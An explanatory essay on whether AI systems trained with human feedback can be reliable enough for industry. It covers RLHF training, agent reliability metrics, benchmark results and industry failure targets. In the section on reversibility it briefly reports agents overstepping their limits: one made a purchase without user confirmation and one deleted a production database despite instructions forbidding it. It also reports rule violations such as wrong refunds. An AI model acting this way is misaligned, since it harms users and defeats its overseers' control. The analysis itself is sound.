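# Can AI systems trained on human feedback be made reliable enough for wide use across industries?

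## How systems learn from human feedback, and the argument against relying on them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's opinions of its output. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and developers then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers first tried the idea on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became famous with ChatGPT. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calls it a default ingredient in many pipelines for training language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants.

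A feedback-trained system is an AI system that developers have tuned using human judgements of its outputs, or a model of those judgements. Such systems are moving into medicine, law, software and customer service, where a wrong answer can cost money or hurt somebody. Much of the dispute over whether industry can rely on them arises because people can like an answer that is wrong.

### The training procedure

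A language model begins as a predictor of text. During pretraining, developers run it over a vast body of writing and adjust its parameters, written θ, so that it gives a high probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in light of the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

That objective has no term for a user's wishes or for the truth. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, attribute invented facts and ignored instructions to it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how a model behaves at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of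 Florida, an internet gambling act and a statement that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size that had been through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

Those later stages took their standard form in InstructGPT, a 2022 project at OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to hire 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, meaning the answers a good assistant should give. The team then trained GPT-3, the pretrained model, to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and it still trains the model token by token, with the same kind of objective as pretraining.

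Learning to imitate demonstrations gets a model to answer questions instead of continuing them. But each demonstration shows only one good answer, not which of two other answers is better. Srivastava and Aggarwal cite studies in which models trained only on demonstrations gave answers that users judged unhelpful, untruthful or unsafe.

So the next stage collects comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had the contractors rank several of the model's answers from best to worst, which yields pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. On these pairs the developers fit a reward model, a model that gives any answer a single score $r(x, y)$. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. The link between scores and human choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published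 in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the wider field, has it in the first form below, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) in the second, which is equivalent:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that people would choose A in 73% of comparisons. A difference of 3 would raise the prediction to 95%.

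Fitting means choosing parameters that make the contractors' choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. If the contractor picked A, the loss on this pair is 0.31. If she picked B, it is 1.31, and the fitting step pulls the two scores towards each other. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to both answers leaves every prediction the same. A high score therefore means that people would probably prefer this answer to a lower-scoring one, not that the medicines are safe together.

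In the last stage the reward model stands in for the contractors. The language model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels at all), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) has the objective in full. With β as the weight of the penalty, it reads:

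$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the fine-tuned model it started from, and the first term is the average score over the prompts in the dataset 𝒟. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from π_ref. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, developers include the penalty in the score by subtracting β(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)). If β is 0.1 and the model now gives answer A twenty times the probability that the starting model gave it, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 0.3, and A's score drops from 2.0 to 1.7.

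The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a hard enough search will find gibberish that scores well. A large β keeps the model close to its demonstrations, while a small β lets it move further away, which can make its outputs better or worse. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's outputs and fitting a new reward model to them.

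The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters, in about 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. These results measure preference, and Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own contractors and researchers.

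### Other kinds of feedback

Several variants change where the signal comes from or how developers apply it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers but skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback hands some or all of the judging to another AI system, often one working from a written list of principles, because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for correct results instead of relying on opinions. This method has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, but it is less useful for tasks where quality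 is a matter of judgement, such as writing a letter to a grieving customer.

Developers of current models combine these methods. Lambert describes the work after pretraining as many rounds of imitation, preference training and automatically checked rewards, with RLHF the dominant form of preference training. So when a deployed model goes wrong, human feedback is one of several possible causes.

### How widely firms use them

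Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of employer businesses said yes, up from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025, according to the running table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use varied widely by sector. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), with data to early May, reports a rate of 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail.

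Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. Part of the gap may arise because a simple count gives tiny firms the same weight as large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms were using AI around the turn of the year, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

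None of these figures isolates feedback-trained systems. The Census question, reproduced in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), listed machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI, so a firm with an old forecasting tool could truthfully answer yes. A yes also doesn't show how much the firm depends on AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives they surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

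The trend in agents matters more for reliability. Agents are systems that write text and also act through software tools, for example by sending an email or changing a database record, so their mistakes can take effect before anybody has read them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that in McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

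### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about this expansion can put the case in five premises.

1. Many industries tolerate only very low failure rates.
2. Feedback training does not secure such rates.
3. Tests of feasible size cannot demonstrate them.
4. Test results may not carry over to actual use.
5. Safeguards and human review do not close the gap.

Therefore, these systems cannot be shown reliable enough for wide deployment.

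The argument's conclusion is about whether anyone can show that a system is reliable. Even if a system failed only once in ten million uses, the sceptic would say that a hospital or a bank should not rely on it without evidence to prove that rate. An engineer can vouch for a component by citing how it was built, its test results, or the protections around it. The premise about training is meant to rule out the first kind of evidence, and the premise about safeguards is meant to rule out the third. Testing faces two separate objections, one about the size of tests and one about their realism, and anyone relying on testing alone has to answer both.

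Industries need low failure rates largely because of the volume of requests. A failure is an outcome or action that is unacceptable under a stated specification. A system that fails once in a thousand requests produces about 50 failures a day if it handles 50,000 requests a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of a failure, and a wrong dose is much worse than a clumsy product description. The sceptic's argument requires strict limits on failure only in enough industries that deployment confined to the rest would not count as wide.

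The sceptic's argument about training can start from the objective above, which maximises an average score. If one answer in 100,000 is a disaster that scores ten points below the usual, it lowers the average by only 0.0001. Eliminating such disasters would therefore barely improve the average, and no other term in the formula caps their rate. Dung and Mai make the broader claim that no single safety technique guarantees a sufficiently high level of safety. They cite the International AI Safety Report 2025, which concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". Because they are writing about catastrophe from highly capable systems, where the required level of safety is extremely high, the sceptic must also argue that the training cannot meet the demands of ordinary industries.

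If a system passes a test of 1,000 cases with no failures, a buyer can still hardly tell whether it fails once in 10,000 uses or once in a million. A system with the higher failure rate would pass about 90% of the time, and one with the lower rate would almost always pass.

Even a far bigger test may use different cases from the ones users bring. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar problem in 2022 when they trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks. The resulting models did slightly worse on prompts from OpenAI's customers than one trained only on the contractors' demonstrations. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, and the team concluded that the public collections did not reflect how people used its models.

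The remaining protections are those around the model, such as filters, a second model that checks the first, and a person who reads the output before release. Dung and Mai calculate that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures are independent. If they all fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still one in ten, so nine of the safeguards add no protection. Sceptics suspect that real safeguards are close to the second case, because a confident, well-written wrong answer can get past both the checking model and a tired reviewer.

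## What reliability means for a feedback-trained system

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated period or number of uses. A pump might have a 99% chance of running for a year in clean water at room temperature, but that figure would not apply if the pump were run in seawater.

People who write about language models often use "reliability" more loosely than engineers do, to mean a high average score on a test. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) use the engineers' meaning. They consider a reliability claim valid only if it defines failure, describes the operating conditions, and comes with evidence.

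### Failure, operating conditions and evidence

The definition of failure has to cover how a system reaches its result as well as the result itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that changes a customer's booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so nobody was harmed. But a thief who guessed a reference could gain access the same way, so an airline would want to count the skipped check as a failure. Feedback training doesn't supply this definition, because a person comparing two transcripts may well prefer the quicker one with no security questions.

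Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and permissions for which a reliability claim holds. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, so the system fails although no single part seems to have broken. A test run while the procedure was current would have missed the problem. Evidence of reliability therefore goes out of date, and a firm that changes a prompt, model, tool or policy has to retest whatever the change affects.

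A firm also needs to know its system's exposure, meaning the number of requests, hours or miles behind each incident count. Without that, a firm that logs 40 incidents in March and 60 in April can't tell whether its system got worse. Even with it, the figures can mislead, as Pan and colleagues show with self-driving cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They studied 479 disengagements (moments when a car left autonomous mode, which need not involve a crash) from four companies. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of about one percentage point. But the monthly counts varied more than they would if the events were independent. Allowing for that raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the team could no longer distinguish the trend from zero.

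Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet supply all three parts for AI agents. What counts as failure is ambiguous, agents meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software and data around them keep changing. The team therefore offers a set of measurable scores as a working substitute for estimating the probability of failure-free operation, while the field develops something better. Their argument seems right for a general assistant that browses the web, but less convincing for an agent that only handles refunds, since an airline can keep that agent's tools and permissions fixed and has years of records of what its customers ask.

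### Accuracy, capability, alignment and safety

Accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right, usually with one attempt per task. A formatting slip and a deleted file each count as one error.

Capability is what a system can do at its best. Evaluators often measure it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This measure suits a programmer who can test ten candidate programs and keep the one that works, but a system serving an airline customer gets only one attempt.

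Alignment is the match between a system's aims and those of the people it works for. Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent could score well on all their reliability measures while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. Safety is about harm, and a chatbot that refuses every request is harmless but would not be a reliable travel agent. The team uses "safety" narrowly, to mean how much damage an agent does when it fails at a legitimate task, and excludes deliberate attacks.

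### Two agents that are both 90% accurate

Suppose two agents face the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves nine of them and always fails the tenth. Agent B solves each task 90% of the time, failing at random. Both are 90% accurate.

A measure called pass^k separates them. It came in with τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. As systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* defines it, pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of the same task. If $p_t$ is the agent's chance of success on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

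$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

Agent A's pass^5 is (9 × 1 + 0)/10 = 0.90. Agent B's is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Rabanser and colleagues use another measure, outcome consistency. They run each task several times, take the share of successful runs $\hat p_t$, and compute

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t - 1\right)^2$$

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is p(1 − p) and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0.

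| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 (at least one success in five) | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| pass^5 (five successes in five) | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

A firm would probably rather deploy agent A, even though agent B looks more capable by pass@5. The firm can find the one task that agent A fails, assign it to a person, and leave the other nine to the agent. It can't do this with agent B, whose failures aren't confined to a particular task.

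Real agents show some of agent B's behaviour. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites τ-bench results in which agents that succeed on 60% of single tries may be only 25% consistent over repeated tries. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a newer commercial test of 18 models on routine enterprise work. Single-attempt scores were 11 to 23 points higher than pass^5, except for three models that were already near zero, and the best agent solved only about half the tasks on all five runs. Toloka is a vendor reporting on its own test, so the size of the gap deserves some caution.

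### The four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and process control handle reliability and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency covers an agent's methods and resource use as well as its outcomes. The team checks whether an agent takes the same kinds of action on each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its use of time and computing varies. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next for the same request is hard to budget for, even if it is always right.

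Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent should do the same thing whether a customer writes "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan." If its accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when customers rephrase their requests, its prompt robustness is 0.75. The team calculates the same ratio for tool failures and changes in data format.

Predictability is about whether an agent's stated confidence helps anyone foresee its failures. The team measures it with a version of the Brier score:

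$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{(c_1 - y_1)^2 + (c_2 - y_2)^2 + \cdots + (c_T - y_T)^2}{T}$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence the agent states for task $i$, between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. The usual Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better, but this version reverses the scale so that higher is better. An agent that states 90% confidence loses 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

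A good score requires both calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if, when it states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. It discriminates if it states higher confidence on the tasks it will solve than on those it will fail. If agents A and B state 90% every time, both are perfectly calibrated and score 0.91. Agent A could raise its score to 1 by stating 100% on the nine tasks it always solves and 0% on the one it always fails. Agent B cannot score higher than 0.91, because nothing about a task indicates whether the next run will go wrong.

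The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how bad the breach is:

$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of tasks with no violation. The other term, $1 - S_{\text{harm}}$, is the average severity across tasks with at least one violation, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If a task has several violations, only the most severe counts.

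The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious violations are rare, and averages hide rare events. Suppose an agent causes a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks and is perfect in every other way. Its safety score is 0.99, and if safety made up a quarter of the average, its overall score would be 0.9975. The team treats any fall in safety as a concern in itself. The separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem, because an agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. A buyer therefore needs to see both how often violations occur and how severe they are, not just the combined score.

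### What changed over 24 months

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People usually answer more than 90% of them correctly. The second was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after a check for errors in the benchmark. An agent passes one of these tasks if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

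Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero wherever they could, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences between servers. Agents may well be less consistent in ordinary use. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In other tests, they changed data formats and made tools fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for violations.

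Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, reports that accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The table compares three of the models on the airline tasks, with scores from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The models come from two companies and differ in size, so the columns don't show how one product changed over time.

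| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

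Compliance improved most clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation across the models. Violations did not become much milder as they became rarer. Rabanser and colleagues describe most of them as low to moderate in severity, but the average weight for GPT-5.5's violating tasks is 0.6, above the weight for medium.

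Calibration also improved a lot, though this may have little to do with models getting better at judging themselves. Rabanser and colleagues report that the agents were overconfident on these tasks. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the figures in the table imply average confidence of 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for GPT-5.5. All three would have been about equally confident, and calibration would have improved because accuracy rose.

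Outcome consistency barely changed. With only 26 tasks, a change from 0.80 to 0.83 could easily be chance. Five runs also overstate an erratic agent's consistency, since agent B would score about 0.71 on average instead of its true 0.64. The preprint's formula had understated consistency by giving zero to any task on which the five runs didn't all agree, until four readers pointed out the mistake and the team corrected it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to go about a task.

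Reliability has improved less on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate on it than their predecessors but no more reliable. Discrimination has hardly improved, and several models still become markedly less accurate when the question is rephrased. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline's booking system limits the ways an agent can go wrong, while an agent that slightly misreads an open-ended question may begin an entirely different search.

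Most models scored close to 1 for coping with broken tools, but the test was easier than it sounds. The researchers made 20% of tool calls run into a fault, but in their published pseudocode the test software then retries up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. If the real code works the same way, only about 2% of calls ended in an error that the agent had to deal with. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score for prompt robustness is not impressive either, because it fails four tasks in five and so has little accuracy to lose.

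These near-perfect scores also affect the headline result, because robustness makes up a third of the overall score and most models had little room to improve on it. Averaged over both tests, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 for the weakest model to 0.87 for the strongest. That range is narrow compared with accuracy, which runs from 17% to 80%, but the gap to a perfect score still shrank from 0.31 to 0.13. "Small improvements" describes outcome consistency fairly but understates the gains in compliance.

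The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published, so the results don't show whether the pattern holds for later models.

### Long tasks

An agent that books a trip may take dozens of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability s, and failures are independent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability

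$$P(\text{success}) = s^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a ten-step task 90% of the time and a fifty-step task only 61% of the time. To complete fifty steps 99% of the time, it would need to get each one right 99.98% of the time.

The steps in a real task are seldom independent. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they are independent, and they cite work in which agents built on the same model often failed together. In a chain of steps, failing together can help. If each of fifty steps fails in 1% of runs, the whole task succeeds 99% of the time when the failures all fall in the same runs, but only half the time when each falls in a different run. Because the error rate per step is consistent with any success rate between 50% and 99%, a firm has to test its agent on whole tasks. An agent that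 notices and fixes its own mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises performance on long tasks with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. If a model failed at a constant rate for each minute of work, one horizon would determine all the others:

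$$h_q = h_{50}\,\log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

Here $q$ is the success rate that a user requires. The 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, and a 99% horizon of a little over four minutes. If a model's measured 80% horizon is less than 0.32 times its 50% horizon, task length isn't the only cause of its failures, and it must also be failing some fairly short tasks. In either case, a firm can learn very little from a 50% horizon of several hours about which jobs it can hand over unsupervised.

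### The agent that is always wrong and the agent that declines

High outcome consistency alone is not a good reason to choose an agent, because an agent that fails every task on every run has a consistency of 1. On GAIA, according to the scores in Princeton's *Benchmark*, Claude 3 Haiku got 12.9% of answers right with an outcome consistency of 0.84, while GPT-5.5 got 62.8% right with a consistency of only 0.60.

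Consistency alone doesn't make an agent reliable. A system that always fails is consistent, but by the engineers' definition its reliability is zero. Consistency does make failures easier to find and to keep out of the operating conditions, as with agent A's tenth task. That only works if someone can recognise the bad tasks in advance, which is much easier for refund requests than for open-ended research.

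It is harder to decide whether an abstention counts as a failure. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests, answers 60 of them with one mistake, and passes the other 40 to a person. If every handover counts as a failure, its failure rate is 41%. If none does, the rate is 1%, or 1.7% of the requests it answered. Pan and colleagues count abstaining or passing a case to a person as reliable behaviour when the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. But an agent that handed over all 100 requests would never make a mistake, so a specification has to define which handovers are legitimate, and a supplier should report the share of requests answered alongside the failure rate.

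To abstain well, an agent has to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that, for most models on the airline tasks, setting aside the tasks on which the model was least confident usually improved accuracy on the rest no more than setting tasks aside at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions. GPT-5.5's seemingly good Brier score of 0.84 is no better than that of an agent with the same accuracy that stated 79.5% confidence on every task. On GAIA, most models' confidence identified likely failures somewhat better than chance. The researchers asked for confidence only after the agent had finished, by which point a real airline would already have paid the refund.

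### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Some people think developers might as well skip these measurements and concentrate on making models more capable, since a model that is always right is also consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues accept the logic but think it matters little in practice. It holds only at perfect accuracy, and current models are far from that on realistic tasks. Benchmark developers also keep making their tests harder as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same score can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. A model that does well on a benchmark may also do much worse when people reword the questions.

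Their own formula suggests that the objection has some force well before accuracy reaches 100%. At accuracy a, outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². At 60% accuracy that floor is 0.04, so the measure adds a great deal of information beyond accuracy. At 90% the floor is 0.64, which is agent B's score, and at 99% it is 0.96. The point about harder benchmarks also matters less to a firm with one fixed, fairly easy job, such as resetting passwords, where a model may reach and maintain near-perfect accuracy.

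An accuracy rate below 100% doesn't limit how severe the errors can be. If one agent misnames a folder in 1% of its tasks and another deletes a folder in 1% of its tasks, both are 99% accurate.

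## How reliable is reliable enough

The first premise of the sceptical argument is that many industries tolerate only very low failure rates. The acceptable rate for a particular use depends on how many requests the system handles, how much harm a failure does, and whether anyone can undo that harm.

### From failure rate to harm

Take a system that handles one million requests a day. If it fails on 0.1% of them, it produces 1,000 failures a day, and if 1% of failures are serious, ten of those are serious. If it fails on 0.001%, there are ten failures a day and one serious failure every ten days on average, or about 36 a year. With N requests a day, a failure rate f and a share s of failures that are serious, the sum is

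$$\text{serious failures per day} = N \times f \times s$$

If a serious failure is a wrong refund of $50, the less reliable system's ten failures a day cost $500, which a firm with a million daily requests will hardly notice. If a serious failure is a patient taking a dangerous dose, ten a day would be a national scandal, and even 36 a year would probably close the service.

Reversibility can matter as much as the failure rate. If staff find and undo 90% of serious failures before they do damage, the 0.1% system leaves one harmful failure a day instead of ten, the same gain as a tenfold cut in failures. Among the incidents that Rabanser and colleagues list, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A shop can refund a purchase, but a deleted database can be restored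 only if somebody kept a copy. A New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice, and a shopkeeper who followed it might not learn it was illegal until an inspector visited.

Volume changes the total harm but not the risk to each user. A clinic whose system handles 1,000 requests a day at a 0.1% failure rate would see about one serious failure a day, a tenth as many as the service handling a million requests a day at 0.001%. But each request at the clinic carries 100 times the risk. A regulator counting injuries would worry more about the larger service, even though a patient would be safer using it.

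### Four ways to set the bar

The simplest method is to set a maximum failure rate and hold everyone to it. Aviation does this, with a target of no more than one failure per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition. Regulators based this target on past accidents. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators then divided that rate equally among the possible catastrophic failure conditions in an aircraft, using 100 as a convenient guess for how many there were.

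A fixed limit on errors doesn't account for the error rate without the system. Suppose a health service allows one missed emergency per 10,000 calls, and a system for sorting calls misses one per 5,000. The system fails the test, but if the receptionists it would replace miss one per 1,000, rejecting it leaves callers with five times the risk of a missed emergency.

Comparing the system with the people who do the job now avoids this mistake. To do this, a firm has to measure human errors using the same definition of failure and the same mix of cases, which many firms have never done. It also has to choose which people to compare against, since an average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones. Even with good data, a human error rate is only what society has put up with so far. Matching it is a poor reason to leave out a cheap extra check that would cut the system's errors tenfold.

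British health and safety law deals with that problem by requiring employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Under a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling, an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a second check would cost $200,000 and halve the 36 serious failures a year in the example. The check would cost about $11,000 for each failure it prevented, which is clearly worth paying to prevent a poisoning but not a $50 refund.

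This test limits which precautions a firm can skip but doesn't cap the remaining danger. If nobody has invented a safeguard that works, a firm could take every practicable precaution and still run a dangerous system. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore also sets a maximum risk. It would normally rule out an activity that exposes members of the public to a yearly risk of death above about one in 10,000, whatever the cost of making it safer.

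The last method is to deploy a system if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. If a successful request is worth b and a failure costs h on average, the benefit per request is b(1 − f) and the harm is fh. The two are equal when

$$f^{*} = \frac{b}{b+h}$$

and any failure rate below f* leaves a net gain. With a benefit of $2 and a cost of $50, the system can fail almost 4% of the time. With a cost of $2 million, it can fail only about once in a million requests. The same rule therefore gives a lax bar for refunds and a very strict one for drug doses.

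But the benefits and harms may fall on different people. A service could every day give a million users $2 each and cost one customer a $1 million house, and still produce a net gain. Compensation can partly make up for a financial loss, but not for a death. This objection is weaker for a medicine, because the patient who takes the risk also stands to benefit.

Some proposals combine these methods. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes one from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). If a developer could show that its AI system made flying safer overall, it could meet an assurance standard one level lower than usual. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and for the rest the standard couldn't fall below a set minimum. This seems a sensible way to give credit for benefits, because a firm couldn't use many small gains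 to excuse a crash.

### What industries require

Outside aviation, the best-known reliability targets come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the circuit that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level sets a per-demand failure target for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and a per-hour target for functions that act more often or run continuously.

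| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below 10⁻⁵, without saying whether it is per demand or per hour. The unit matters because the standard puts 10⁻⁵ per demand at the strict end of SIL 4, but 10⁻⁵ per hour at the lax end of SIL 1.

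A supplier could exploit this. In the example with a 0.001% failure rate, one request in ten million ends in a serious failure. That is 100 times better than the strict end of SIL 4 if failures are counted per demand. For a user who sends one request an hour, the rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is SIL 2. Across all users, it is about 0.004 serious failures an hour, about 400 times the limit for SIL 1. The per-demand count is plainly wrong for a service that answers a million requests a day. The choice between the two hourly rates depends on whether the requirement is meant to protect each user or limit the total harm.

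These numbers also don't cover every kind of failure. In aviation and under IEC 61508, engineers calculate probabilities mainly for random hardware failures. A software bug is a design mistake, so it causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. For software, the rules instead require a disciplined development process that gets stricter as the possible harm grows. A sceptic who wants proof that a language model's failure rate is one in a billion is therefore asking for a kind of proof that the rules don't require for conventional flight software.

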